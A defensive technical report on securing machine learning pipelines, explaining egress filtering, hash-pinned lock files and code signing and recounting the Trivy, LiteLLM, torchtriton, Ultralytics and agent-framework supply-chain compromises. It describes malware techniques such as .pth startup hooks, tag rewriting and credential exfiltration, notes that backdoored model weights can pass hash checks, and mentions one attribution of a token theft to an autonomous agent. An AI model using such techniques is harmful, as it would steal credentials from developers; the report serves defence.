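# Egress filtering, dependency pinning and code signing for securing machine learning pipelines

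## What a machine learning pipeline takes in, runs and sends out

A machine learning pipeline is the chain of steps and machines that gathers data, trains or adapts a model, tests it, packages it and serves it. The people who run a pipeline write only a small part of its software and download the rest, mostly from registries, which are public or private stores of packages, container images or models (PyPI is the main one for Python). The downloaded software runs on machines that also hold private data, passwords and finished models, and can often connect to any address on the internet.

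Three controls limit the harm that a bad download can do. Pinning fixes each dependency (a piece of outside software that a program needs) to one exact version or, in its strict form, one exact file. Code signing attaches a cryptographic signature to software so that others can check who signed it and whether it has changed. Egress filtering restricts which outbound network connections a machine may make. It is used together with isolation, which means running code where it can reach as little as possible. Software teams of every kind use these controls, but where to put them in a machine learning pipeline and what they will break there depend on what the pipeline takes in and sends out.

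### The stages and what each one holds

*Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)* (2025), a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), divides the work into nine stages, from planning to monitoring the model in use. The stages form a loop because new data from the running model feeds the next round of training. Five stages are enough to follow the files and connections. Suppose a company wants to adapt a freely downloadable language model to answer its customers' questions, and has a few years of support conversations to train it on.

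The pipeline first collects data. A scheduling program such as Apache Airflow starts the jobs that fetch the conversations, and other programs clean them, remove duplicates and attach labels. Each program brings its own plugins and connectors, and the company may add a public dataset. A thief at this stage would want the conversations and the passwords to the database they came from.

Training runs on machines with graphics processors, usually from a container image, which bundles a program with the system libraries it needs. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) notes that training and serving often share a prebuilt image from a registry such as Nvidia's, so one update changes both. An image can also build on several earlier images and install packages from several registries, in which case no single file lists everything in it. In addition to the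 image, training uses a framework such as PyTorch, the packages the training script loads, and the base model from a hub such as Hugging Face.

The training machine reads the private data in full and produces the model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model. Anyone who copies the weights could run the model on other hardware, beyond the reach of the developer's monitoring and safeguards. For this reason, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) makes protecting weights central to its security standard. The company in the example would lose less from such a theft because its base model is public, though the adapted weights may still reveal information from the conversations.

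Testing brings in benchmark datasets and the programs that run them. If the company pays for another firm's model to grade the answers, the testing machine also holds an API key, the secret string that a program presents to an online service.

A build and release system (often called CI/CD), which automatically tests, builds and publishes software, then packages the model with its serving code. It takes in compilers, build scripts and ready-made steps that strangers wrote. It may hold little private data, but Cesarano and Monperrus point out that such systems have credentials for package, model and container registries and for the production machines, and that a single system may publish to all of them.

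Last, a serving program such as vLLM loads the weights and answers customers' questions. These questions are new private data, and the machine may also hold keys to the documents and outside tools that the model uses.

All five stages have legitimate reasons to send something out. Egress filtering usually uses an allowlist, which permits the items on it and blocks everything else. This company's allowlist would have to include roughly the following.

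| Stage | Where connections go | What they carry out |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Databases, data providers, internal storage | Queries and logins; the cleaned dataset |
| Training | Package registry, model hub, experiment tracker, storage | Download requests; the settings and scores of each run; saved copies of the weights |
| Testing | Benchmark hosts, other firms' model services | Download requests; test questions and answers |
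| Packaging and release | Package, container and model registries; production machines | Finished packages, images and weights |
| Serving | Customers, logging services, outside tools | Answers; usage records; requests to the tools |

An experiment tracker is a service, such as MLflow or Weights & Biases, that records how each training run went. The table includes downloads because a download begins with an outbound request, so a team that cuts a training machine off from the internet can no longer install anything on it. The controls also need to be applied at more than one stage. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists both supply chain security and network segmentation (dividing a network so that machines can reach only certain others) under all four of its phases, from design to operation.

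### The three steps of an attack

In attacks through outside software, the code tends to enter the pipeline, run with the pipeline's privileges, and send something out. In an example from OpenSSF, a data scientist installs an altered charting library to watch a training run, and the library also copies the training data to an attacker.

The best counts of what malicious packages do come from npm, the JavaScript package registry. In *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) sorted 6,420 malicious package versions by behaviour. The most common behaviour was running system commands, which 4,483 versions did. Exfiltration, which means moving data out of a system without permission, occurred in 4,350. Of the 4,207 versions that collected data, 4,144 also exfiltrated data.

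The study is good evidence for the order of events but weaker evidence about what thieves usually take. "Data collection" in the study means gathering details such as the machine's name and the user's name, and the researchers classed only 232 versions as credential theft. They also located most of the malicious code with two scanners, one of which focuses on exfiltration and commands, which probably skews the counts.

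The second step often requires only that someone install the package. npm automatically runs a package's install scripts with the user's full privileges, before anyone calls the package's code. Of the malicious versions, 82% declared such a script, compared with the figure of about 2% that Guo and colleagues cite for npm packages in general. Python packages can also run code during installation. *Unveiling Malicious Logic* (2025), an analysis of 370 Python packages, counted 155 instances of code that ran at installation and 25 of code that ran when a program first loaded the package.

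Pinning and signing act on the first step. An installer with a strict list refuses any file not on it, so it won't install a poisoned release just because it is the newest, and a signature check rejects a file from the wrong publisher. Isolation acts on the second step by limiting the files and keys that any running code can reach. Egress filtering acts on the third by restricting what leaves the machine, since a stolen key is of little use to a thief until it gets out. Anthropic's list of attack routes is similar, with four ways of getting in, one of gaining further privileges, and one of taking data out.

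Some attacks bring in no outside code and send nothing out. OpenSSF describes an insider who edits a configuration file so that training draws 70% of its data, instead of half, from the less trustworthy of two sources. This makes the model worse, and egress filtering would not prevent it.

### Why these pipelines are more exposed than most software

Ordinary software has long dependency lists too. Guo and colleagues cite a figure that the average npm package implicitly trusts 79 packages from other people. Machine learning stacks seem to be larger still. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference stack of 48 open-source projects, with at least one for every job in an AI system. These projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, and the total rises to 11,508 packages with transitive dependencies, which are those that other dependencies bring in. The dependencies added nearly four lines of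 code for every line in the chosen projects. Few teams would run all 48 projects, and the study has no ordinary stack for comparison, so it gives a better idea of how many dependencies a machine learning stack can have than of how much it differs from ordinary software. The total is also an undercount, because the researchers did not trace transitive dependencies for C and C++ code.

The software also changes quickly. LiteLLM, a widely used tool that lets programs call many companies' models, was at version 1.82.7 in March 2026, according to Mozilla.ai's post *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*. It had reached 1.107.0 by October, when Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026) examined it in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*. If the project skipped no numbers, that is a new minor version every eight or nine days. Many users install whatever is newest. PyPI's *Incident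 Report* (2026) estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installs were unpinned. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, says security gets too little attention partly because of competitive pressure to deploy models fast.

Pipelines also hold keys and other credentials. When attackers poisoned LiteLLM in March 2026, the package took SSH keys (which open remote machines), cloud and Kubernetes credentials, API keys and database passwords from the machines that installed it. Any of these can be worth more than the machine. *Towards Secure MLOps* cites IBM research in which valid credentials on commercial pipeline platforms were enough to steal models and training data. Registry keys let the thief poison more packages, and cloud keys let the thief use expensive AI models at someone else's expense. After a second compromise of LiteLLM in October, the attacker was trying out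 stolen Amazon credentials for this last purpose within about four and a half hours of the upload, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026).

Finally, some model file formats can hold code that runs as soon as someone loads the file, so a team that checks its packages but not its models can still end up running malicious code. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, count the replacement of a model with malware among the significant risks of openly shared models, and note that real attacks have already exploited some of these risks.

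### Hashes, keys and signatures

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing any part of the file gives a different one. With a good hash function, nobody can in practice construct a second file with the same hash. For example, the file llm-0.18a0-py3-none-any.whl, an early version of Simon Willison's Python package llm, has a 64-character hash that begins dde98995 and ends 526976da. Anyone who has that hash from a trustworthy place can download the file from anywhere, compute its hash and check that the two match. Strict pinning automates this check for every dependency.

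The weak point is the trustworthy place. An attacker who can replace a file on a website can often replace the hash printed beside it. Signatures get round this with a pair of keys, two values that belong together mathematically. The publisher keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to everyone. Signing and checking then go as follows, where H is the hash function:

1. The publisher computes h = H(file), and from it the signature s = Sign(private key, h).
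2. The publisher distributes the file together with s.
3. The user computes h′ = H(file as received) and runs Verify(public key, h′, s).

The check succeeds only if h′ equals h and s came from the private key that matches the public key. If someone alters the LLM file on its way to a user, h′ changes and the check fails. It also fails if an attacker signs a different file with another private key, provided the user has the right public key.

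That proviso matters because an attacker could offer a false public key along with the false file, so someone has to vouch that a key belongs to a particular publisher. For llm, the publisher on record is an automated workflow, publish.yml, in Willison's GitHub repository. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* explains that Sigstore, a framework for signing software, issues a certificate that ties a short-lived public key to such an identity. PyPI can then offer users a signature that ties a file's hash to a named identity. The method works whatever the file contains, and *Sentry* (2025) applies it to datasets and models.

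### Integrity, origin and safety

A person who installs llm might want to know whether the file is unchanged (integrity), who made it (origin), and what it will do when it runs (safety). A matching hash establishes integrity, and a valid signature establishes both integrity and origin. Neither establishes safety, but it is easy to assume that a verified package is safe because the green tick beside it looks like approval. PyPI warns against this assumption. A valid signature proves that the signer had access to a certain identity while the package was being built, and the user must still decide whether to trust that identity. If an attacker controls the build system, malware built there will carry a genuine signature.

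Model weights are harder to verify than ordinary software. An outsider can sometimes rebuild a program from its source code and check that the hash matches, which shows that nobody added anything during the build. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that this check fails for trained models because small variations in the order and rounding of calculations build up over millions of steps, so two runs of the same procedure give different weights. A model with a hidden backdoor can therefore have a correct hash and a complete set of valid signatures, and retraining it to compare hashes would not show whether someone had tampered with it.

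Finding out whether a package is safe requires inspecting its code, and inspection is imperfect. The best detector that Guo and colleagues tested missed about 400 of the 6,420 malicious versions and wrongly flagged 108 of 7,288 harmless packages. At that rate, scanning the 11,508 packages in Cesarano and Monperrus's stack would raise about 170 false alarms. The detector compares code with known malware, so it would probably miss new kinds of attack more often. Isolation and egress filtering work without determining whether code is harmful, because they limit all packages equally.

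## How attackers have poisoned AI software packages

Most malware on PyPI arrives as a new package, often named one typo away from a popular one so that people install it by accident. In its report on the LiteLLM attack, PyPI describes a different method, in which the attacker inserts code into a package that many people already use. The attacker needs either a weakness in the project's release process or a token stolen from one of its developers. Users don't have to make a mistake, because their machines routinely install the next version.

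### Two early cases: torchtriton and Ultralytics

In December 2022 an attacker exploited the way pip, the standard Python installer, chooses between package registries. PyTorch's nightly test builds depended on a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch hosted on its own registry. Nobody had used that name on PyPI, the public registry, so the attacker uploaded a malicious package under it. Users who followed PyTorch's instructions had pip search both registries, and pip installed the attacker's package instead of PyTorch's.

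When a program loaded the fake torchtriton package, the malware collected SSH keys, environment variables (settings that often include passwords) and up to a thousand files from the user's home directory. It sent the data out through DNS, the system that translates domain names into network addresses. The malware put the stolen data into a long domain name and requested its address, and DNS forwarded the request to the attacker's server. The attack could affect anyone who used pip to install a PyTorch nightly build on Linux between 25 and 30 December. PyTorch's maintainers then renamed the dependency and reserved the new name on PyPI.

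In December 2024, an attacker compromised the build system of Ultralytics, which makes a popular package for recognising objects in images. The system ran a job whenever an outsider proposed a change to the code (a pull request), and the job inserted the name of the outsider's branch into a command. The attacker wrote a command into the branch name, and the build system executed it. This let the attacker tamper with the cache, the stored files that later builds reuse, and the next release, 8.3.41, contained a program that mined cryptocurrency on users' machines. Users noticed unusually high processor use. Ultralytics released 8.3.42 as a fix, but it came from the same tampered build and contained the same miner. A few days later, the attacker uploaded two more malicious versions using a PyPI token that was still valid.

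### How attackers took over the Trivy scanner

The LiteLLM attack of March 2026 began in a different project, Trivy, a free scanner from Aqua Security that checks container images and code for known vulnerabilities. Thousands of projects run Trivy in their build systems. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* points out that a scanner has to read nearly everything on the machine it checks, including settings and memory. Whoever controls the scanner can therefore collect secrets without breaking into anything else.

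Trivy's build system had a fault much like the one at Ultralytics. One of its workflows on GitHub, which hosts the code, used a trigger called pull_request_target. This trigger starts a job when an outsider opens a pull request and runs it with the project's own privileges. PyPI now tells maintainers to avoid it. In late February someone used the fault to steal a powerful access token. Sources disagree about who did it. *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged* (Otto, 2026) blames TeamPCP, the criminal group behind the attacks that followed. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) attributes the theft to an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw, and Trend Micro attributes it to a person using the name MegaGame10418.

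Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) reports that the replacement was incomplete and left the attacker with some working credentials. Aqua also did not replace all the credentials at once, so the attacker may have seen some of the new tokens as they came into use.

On 19 March, at 17:43 UTC, TeamPCP used what was left. Projects that run Trivy on GitHub usually refer to it by a version tag, a readable label that points to one saved state of the code (a commit). Anyone with enough access to the repository can move a tag to a different commit. The attackers moved 76 of the 77 version tags of trivy-action, the ready-made step that runs the scanner, and all seven tags of its companion step, setup-trivy. Pipelines that had used the same tag for years fetched new code the next time they ran. Minutes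 later, the attackers also used Trivy's own release system to publish a malicious version of the scanner, 0.69.4.

To disguise their changes, the attackers built a new commit for each trivy-action tag by taking the latest genuine code, replacing one file, and copying the author, dates and description from the commit the tag had previously pointed to. A careful reader could still have spotted the forgery, because a commit dated 2021 appeared to follow one from March 2026, and the forged commits lacked the GitHub signatures that the originals had. But few people recheck the history of a tag they already use. GitHub's release page also showed an "Immutable" badge beside the poisoned tags, possibly because the attackers had locked the releases after changing them.

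The first half of the 204-line replacement file stole credentials, and the second half ran the normal scan, so the job finished with the expected output. On GitHub's machines, the malware searched the memory of the program that runs build jobs, where it could find secrets in readable form. On companies' own machines, it searched more than 50 locations for keys and passwords. It encrypted what it found and sent it to an address that misspelled Aqua's name. If that failed and the malware had a suitable token, it created a public repository in the victim's own GitHub account and uploaded the encrypted data there. This route stays open on any machine that is allowed to reach GitHub.

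Aqua says it identified and contained the attack within about three hours, but its own list of exposure times shows that the poisoned trivy-action remained available until 05:40 the next morning. The attackers still had access on 22 March, when they published two more malicious Trivy images on Docker Hub, a public registry for containers, and made some of Aqua's internal repositories public.

### LiteLLM, 24 March 2026

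LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy as a security check. According to SOCRadar, the build system installed Trivy without pinning a version, so it automatically installed the malicious one. The malware then copied the token LiteLLM used to publish its releases to PyPI.

At 10:39 UTC on 24 March the attackers published LiteLLM 1.82.7, though accounts differ on how. CloudSEK, a security company that later studied the stolen files, wrote that LiteLLM's poisoned build had produced and published the release. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that the attacker bypassed the build system and uploaded the files directly. CloudSEK told The Hacker News (2026) that its own evidence concerned how the attackers obtained the credential, while LiteLLM's concerned how they used it. Schaumann's *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* (2026) relayed the official advisory to a security mailing list, and the advisory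 also describes an exposed token followed by an upload. A direct upload also fits LiteLLM's finding that its source repository was clean, which means that reading the code on GitHub before installing the package would not have revealed the attack.

In version 1.82.7, the malicious code was in proxy_server.py, the file that runs LiteLLM as a central gateway to models from many companies. The code ran only when a program loaded that part of the package. Version 1.82.8, released 13 minutes later, kept the altered file and added a second one, litellm_init.pth, which ran even if no program loaded LiteLLM.

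### How a startup hook works

A .pth file is a text file in site-packages, the directory where Python keeps installed packages. It normally lists additional directories where Python should look for code. Python reads every .pth file in site-packages each time it starts, and executes any line that begins with the word "import". A file used this way is called a startup hook. Some legitimate tools use startup hooks, for example to begin measuring a program before its first line runs.

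The attack on 1.82.8 therefore went as follows:

1. The user, or an automated job, installed a package that required LiteLLM.
2. pip placed litellm_init.pth in site-packages with the rest of the files.
3. The next Python program to start in that environment, whatever it was, executed the hook.
4. The hook launched a second Python process, which decoded and ran the credential stealer.

On a training machine, the program in step 3 could be a data-cleaning script, a notebook or pip itself, so a team couldn't rule out an infection by searching its own code for uses of LiteLLM. Other packages, including the experiment tracker MLflow and several frameworks for building AI agents, brought it in as a transitive dependency.

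Python's core developers have known for years about the risk of executing code from .pth files. Trend Micro reports that recent Python versions skip hidden .pth files, but that a proposal to stop executing code from any .pth file remains unresolved because it would break legitimate programs. The existing restriction did not affect litellm_init.pth because that file is not hidden.

### What the malware took and how a user noticed it

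The malware took keys and passwords stored on the machine as well as some stored elsewhere. It requested the machine's temporary credentials from the cloud provider's metadata service, which gives each rented machine information about itself. If it found Amazon credentials, it immediately used them to fetch more secrets from Amazon's online vault. A team that kept its passwords off the disk could still lose them if the machine had permission to read the vault.

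The malware also tried to spread through Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across a group of machines. Where it had access, it tried to start a highly privileged container on every machine and install a backdoor on each. The backdoor was named "System Telemetry Service" and checked the attackers' server every 50 minutes for another program to run. When Trend Micro looked, the server was returning a YouTube link, and the backdoor was programmed to run nothing when it received one. Trend Micro found the code for spreading and for running further programs, but no confirmed case in which either had worked.

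The malware encrypted the stolen data with a random key, then encrypted that key with the attackers' public key. Only the attackers could decrypt the data, so a company that had recorded its outgoing traffic could not tell from the recording what had been stolen. The malware sent the data to an address that contained LiteLLM's name but was unrelated to the project and had been registered no more than about a day earlier.

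A bug in the malware exposed the attack, which no security product had caught. Callum McMahon, a researcher at the company FutureSearch, was testing a plugin for the code editor Cursor that brought in LiteLLM. The malware kept starting new processes until his machine ran out of memory. This probably happened because the process that the .pth file launched to carry out the theft was also a Python process, so it read the same file on starting and launched another. Engineers elsewhere saw production systems fail in the same way. Trend Micro thinks the theft might have gone on for days or weeks without this bug.

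After someone reported the malware on LiteLLM's GitHub page, hijacked accounts flooded the discussion with empty praise, probably to slow down the people responding to the attack. The security company StepSecurity counted at least 196 such comments.

### How long it lasted and how far it spread

PyPI reports that users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. It received the first of 13 user reports 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. PyPI blocked further installs by quarantining the package 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload. LiteLLM says the versions were live for about 40 minutes, and several news reports repeat that figure.

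The longer time, 2 hours and 32 minutes, is more likely to be right. PyPI carried out the quarantine, and its count of 119,000 downloads is too high for 40 minutes. That would mean almost 3,000 downloads a minute of the two bad versions alone, when LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installs a minute across all versions. Over the longer time, the downloads come to about 780 a minute, a plausible share for users who always take the newest version. LiteLLM tells users to suspect any install up to 16:00 UTC that day, which is the safer limit to use.

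Download counts are a poor measure of the number of victims. An automated build may download the same package hundreds of times a day, and LiteLLM 1.82.7 did nothing on a machine that never loaded the gateway. Users of LiteLLM's official container image were not affected because the image pins its dependencies.

In August 2026 CloudSEK published a searchable list of more than 2,500 organisations, including Nvidia, Cisco and Volkswagen. It had obtained about 434,000 files that it believed the attackers had captured, and it worked out from their contents whose machines they came from. CloudSEK told The Hacker News that one file corresponds roughly to one run of one build job, so a single busy pipeline can account for many files. A "high confidence" match means CloudSEK is fairly sure who owned the machine, but does not show whether anyone used a stolen credential. SecurityWeek's *Over 2,500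 Organizations Impacted by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* goes further than this evidence by presenting the figures as organisations and pipelines that the LiteLLM attack had affected.

Most of the exposure also seems to have come from Trivy. SOCRadar examined records for 2,188 of the organisations and found that 2,085 (95%) showed activity before the malicious LiteLLM versions became available on 24 March, while only 103 first appeared that day. The earliest record dates from 18:05 UTC on 19 March, 18 minutes after the malicious Trivy release. SecurityWeek later added a correction attributing most of the exposure to Trivy. The count of 103 is a weak guide to the damage from LiteLLM, because the files come from build systems and would probably miss the laptops and servers on which people had installed it. Organisations already exposed through Trivy could also have lost more credentials through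 LiteLLM.

The number of secrets listed varies widely between organisations. One organisation has 3,459, all from six files, while Volkswagen's entry shows 2,242 pipeline runs and no secrets. Of the credentials that matter most to AI teams, SOCRadar found Amazon access keys from 321 organisations and OpenAI keys from 157.

Only a few organisations have confirmed harm. The AI company Mercor said the malicious LiteLLM versions had affected it and that it had contained unauthorised activity. The security company Checkmarx said attackers used credentials from the Trivy attack to enter its repositories and publish malicious files. The European Union's computer emergency team concluded with high confidence that the Trivy attack led to the compromise of a European Commission account on Amazon's cloud, from which the thieves took about 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data.

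### mistralai and agent-framework

On 11 May 2026, researchers at Aikido Security discovered malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages. One was version 2.4.6 of mistralai, which Python programs use to call Mistral AI's models. LiteLLM, which checked whether its own users were at risk, reported that the malware ran as soon as a program imported mistralai. LiteLLM contacts Mistral's service without loading the package, so its users were safe unless they had installed mistralai for another purpose.

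The researchers named the campaign Mini Shai-Hulud after a worm, a program that spreads by itself. Trend Micro described an earlier TeamPCP worm, which followed the Trivy attack in March and spread through the npm registry by stealing publishing tokens from build machines. It listed all the packages that each token could publish and released a malicious version of each, infecting 28 packages from one publisher in less than a minute. No human reviewer could respond that quickly, and when a developer maintains many packages, one stolen token puts the users of all of them at risk.

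The attack on Microsoft's agent-framework, a package for building AI agents, was much smaller. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026), an analysis by the security company Wiz, reports that someone uploaded version 1.26.1 to PyPI at 20:35 UTC on 17 November 2026 and version 1.26.2 at 21:08, and that both were gone by about 21:30. Both versions used a startup hook, as LiteLLM 1.82.8 did. In version 1.26.1, the .pth file held a single line that imported a module disguised as a tool for collecting usage statistics.

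This stealer avoided the mistake that had exposed the LiteLLM malware. Before doing anything significant, it set a marker in its environment that kept any process it started from running the stealer again. It mainly targeted Microsoft's Azure cloud and requested access tokens for 12 kinds of resource, including machine learning services and container registries. It also looked for Hugging Face tokens. The second version added a way to get temporary Azure access from GitHub's build machines, even where the project had stored no password there. It also used different file names, so a search for only the first version's names would have missed it.

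The attacker made a poor choice in giving the stealer one fixed destination, a free public service that stops recording incoming web requests after 100 on its free tier. Wiz confirmed that the service had captured at most 50. A low number is unsurprising because the package gets about 41,000 downloads a week, or roughly 220 in 55 minutes. Each request could still contain working credentials for a company's cloud account and registries.

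Wiz had not confirmed how the attacker got in when it published its analysis that evening. It had found no matching release in Microsoft's repository and no malicious code on the main branch. The first bad version also lacked the source archive and companion package that normally accompany each release. This suggests that someone built the package elsewhere and uploaded it directly, as happened with LiteLLM in March. Attackers had compromised another Microsoft package, durabletask, earlier in the year after stealing its PyPI token, but Wiz had not linked the two incidents.

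### How stolen credentials lead to the next attack

Attacks were unusually numerous in 2026 partly because each one gave attackers the means to carry out others. PyPI describes a cycle in which malware steals publishing tokens from developers who install a poisoned package, and the thieves use those tokens to poison the developers' own packages. The Trivy attack alone led to the npm worm and to attacks on two PyPI packages, LiteLLM and telnyx. The malicious telnyx releases stayed up for 3 hours and 42 minutes. The Trivy attack also gave the attackers a way into KICS, Checkmarx's scanner for configuration files, where they moved all 35 version tags as they had done with Trivy's.

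Developers' tools are especially useful to the thieves because the people who install them tend to publish software too. *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026) reports that TeamPCP claimed at least 3,800 of GitHub's code repositories in May, after one GitHub developer had installed a poisoned extension. Around the same time, after the worm's source code appeared online, the group offered $1,000 for the largest attack carried out with it. The group scored entrants by the download counts of the packages they compromised and planned to buy any valuable access they obtained.

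Australian police arrested two men aged 21 and 23 on 26 August 2026 and laid a total of 14 charges against them. Police allege that both belonged to TeamPCP. The investigation began in April and involved the FBI. *Australian police arrest two men accused of widespread open-source software hacking* (Vicens, 2026) reports a police estimate that more than 1,000 organisations were potentially compromised and more than 500,000 credentials stolen. The arrests may not stop the attacks. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security told Otto that "there will be another TeamPCP", and a Google analyst described the group to Krebs as a community of skilled individuals around one central figure.

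Stolen credentials can also still work after the malicious package has been removed from PyPI. The FBI warned in July that criminals were likely to use the campaign's stolen credentials long after the original theft, and SOCRadar has seen a broker offering more than 150 gigabytes of the stolen data on Telegram. Replacing every exposed key is difficult, as Aqua discovered in March. LiteLLM spent the following months strengthening its release process, but attackers got in again in October with a key that, Martin reports, LiteLLM had accidentally published in May and never revoked.

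## Pinning packages, container images and build tools

The LiteLLM malware of March 2026 reached machines whose owners had let the installer pick the version. Strict pinning prevents this and works for Python packages, container images and the ready-made steps in a build system.

### How an installer chooses versions

When a user runs `pip install tea`, pip has to find out which packages `tea` depends on and choose a version of everything. pip's *Dependency Resolution* illustrates this process, called dependency resolution, with imaginary packages. pip takes the newest version of `tea`, reads that it needs `spoon` and `cup`, and takes the newest version of each. If the newest `cup` doesn't work with the chosen `spoon`, pip tries the next older `cup`, and continues until all the versions are compatible.

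When dependencies are not pinned, the same command can install different software from one day to the next, because the result depends on what the registry holds at the time. An attacker who publishes a higher version of a package will usually reach every machine that resolves its dependencies afterwards, as long as the new version is compatible with the other packages.

### From version ranges to hashes

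A team can limit which versions of a package pip can install by adding a version constraint after the package's name. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* examined the 2,337 PyPI packages that depend directly on LiteLLM to identify which of their constraints would have allowed the malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8.

| Condition | Example | Packages | Accepts the malware? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | `litellm` | 283 | Yes |
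| Minimum version only | `litellm>=1.80` | 1,388 | Yes |
| Range that includes 1.82 | `litellm>=1.0,<2.0` | 383 | Yes |
| Range that ends before 1.82 | `litellm>=1.0,<1.82` | 74 | No |
| One exact version | `litellm==1.80.0` | 209 | No |

In total, 88% of the packages would have let the malware in. Their loose version requirements aren't necessarily careless, because many packages on PyPI are libraries, which people install alongside other libraries. If two libraries require different exact versions of LiteLLM, pip can't install both libraries together. Strict pinning therefore belongs in the finished application, such as a training job or a serving program. A library's own lock file protects the library's builds but not the people who install the library.

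An exact version is still not strict enough. The line `litellm==1.80.0` fixes the version of LiteLLM but not the versions of its dependencies, so pip resolves those again at each install. The strictest level is a lock file, which lists every direct and transitive dependency with its exact version and the hashes of the files that pip may accept.

Many teams use the output of `pip freeze` instead of a lock file. The output lists installed packages and their versions, but PyPI warns that it is not a lock file because it contains no hashes.

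### Making a lock file and installing from it

The procedure has four steps:

1. Write down the direct dependencies. In MLflow's *Secure Installs*, the instructions for installing that experiment tracker, this is a file called requirements.in with the single line `mlflow==3.10.1`. Projects that use uv, a newer installer from the company Astral, list them in pyproject.toml.
2. Resolve once and record the result. The command is `pip-compile --generate-hashes` for requirements.in and `uv lock` for a uv project.
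3. Store the lock file with the source code, so that every change to it goes through review.
4. Make every machine install from the lock file in strict mode.

Suppose a data-cleaning script needs the package cattrs, which in turn needs attrs. In the format that pip reads, the lock file could look like this:

```
cattrs==24.1.2 \
    --hash=sha256:67c7495b760168d931a10233f979b28dc04daf853b30752246f4f8471c6d68d0
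attrs==25.1.0 \
    --hash=sha256:c75a69e28a550a7e93789579c22aa26b0f5b83b75dc4e08fe092980051e1090a
```

A package with separate files for Windows and Linux would have several hashes, one for each file.

pip downloads each file, computes its SHA-256 hash and looks for the result in the list. If the hash isn't there, pip stops with an error that begins "THESE PACKAGES DO NOT MATCH THE HASHES" and doesn't install the packages. It also stops if a package needs a dependency that the file doesn't list. According to pip's *Secure installs*, a single hash anywhere in the file normally turns on checking for every package, since an attacker could otherwise get in through the one that lacked a hash.

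The hashes have to come from the team's own file. Pip also checks the hash that PyPI puts in each download link, but that check detects only damaged downloads, not tampering on the server.

*Use “pip install” safely*, a guide for Python developers, recommends this command for the fourth step:

```
python -m pip install --require-hashes --no-deps \
    --only-binary :all: -r requirements.txt
```

The `--require-hashes` option makes pip fail if the requirements file has no hashes at all. `--no-deps` tells pip to install only the packages listed in the file. `--only-binary :all:` makes pip refuse source distributions, which it must build by running code from the package on the user's machine. pip then accepts only wheels, which it unpacks without running their code, though a wheel can still contain malware that runs later, such as a startup hook.

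When a package has no wheel for a given machine, the team has to build it from source. pip fetches the build tools into a separate environment, so those tools need pins too. Until recently, a team could pin them in the same constraints file (a list of allowed versions) that it used for everything else. According to PyPA's *Announcement* (2026), pip 26.2 ends this, and build tools now need their own list, which the team supplies with `--build-constraint`.

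In uv, the strict command `uv sync --locked` installs what the lock file lists, removes anything else from the project's environment, and fails if the lock file no longer matches the dependencies in pyproject.toml. The `--frozen` option uses the lock file without checking for a match. *Python dependencies with uv*, a guide from the Office of the Public Guardian, a British government agency, uses `--locked` for automated tests and `--frozen` for building container images.

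Each of these tools began with its own file format, but in April 2025 Python's developers approved a common one, pylock.toml. The Python Packaging User Guide's *pylock.toml Specification* requires at least one hash for every wheel and source archive, or the exact commit for code that comes straight from a repository. It also forbids the installer from picking a different wheel based on what is available online.

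Support for the standard is still uneven. uv can export its lock file to pylock.toml. pip has been able to install from a pylock.toml file since version 26.1, in April 2026, but Stéphane warned in *Announcement* that this feature was experimental and that pip might drop it. The `pip lock` command, which writes these files, is also experimental, and its output is guaranteed only for the Python version and type of machine that produced it. In *What's new in pip 26.1*, Willison (2026) used it to lock two packages, Datasette and llm, and got a 519-line file. Few reviewers will read that many lines closely, so it helps to keep each update small.

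### What a hash adds to an exact version

An exact version identifies a release, but a release on PyPI is a collection of files that can grow. Nobody can replace an existing file with another of the same name, because PyPI has refused to reuse filenames since January 2015, when *Closing the Delete File + Re-upload File Loophole* (Stufft, 2015) announced the change. For years afterwards, however, a project could add new files to a release of any age.

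*Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?*, a proposal on Python's discussion forum, explains how an attacker could exploit the ability to add files to an existing release. Installers prefer the wheel that most closely fits the user's machine, so an attacker who had stolen a project's token could add a malicious wheel for, say, one Python version on Linux to a release that people had trusted for years. The version number would stay the same, so a pin such as `spam==1.2.3` would allow the file. A lock file made before the upload would block it because the new wheel's hash wouldn't be listed.

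PyPI has since closed most of this gap. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) explains that the registry refuses new files for any release more than 14 days old, under a change its developers merged on 8 July 2026. PyPI knew of no attack that had exploited the gap, and thought this was only because attackers hadn't noticed it. Discussion of the change had stalled in 2024 because some projects added files for new Python versions to old releases. When PyPI's staff checked, only 56 of the 15,000 most popular projects had done so for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after a release.

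PyPI tells users not to rely yet on the rule that closes older releases to new files, because no standard defines it and installers cannot check whether a release is closed. The rule also leaves every recent release open, and LiteLLM publishes so often that its newest release would nearly always be one of them. Hashes protect against files added later and against a mirror or cache that serves an altered copy.

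### Container images and build actions

Container images have a similar weakness. People usually refer to an image by a tag, such as `python:3.14.6-slim`, and whoever controls the image can point the tag at different contents. An image's digest is a hash of those contents, so it can't come to mean something else. The Office of the Public Guardian's guide puts both in the first line of its build file (shortened here):

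```
FROM python:3.14.6-slim@sha256:b877e50b…
```

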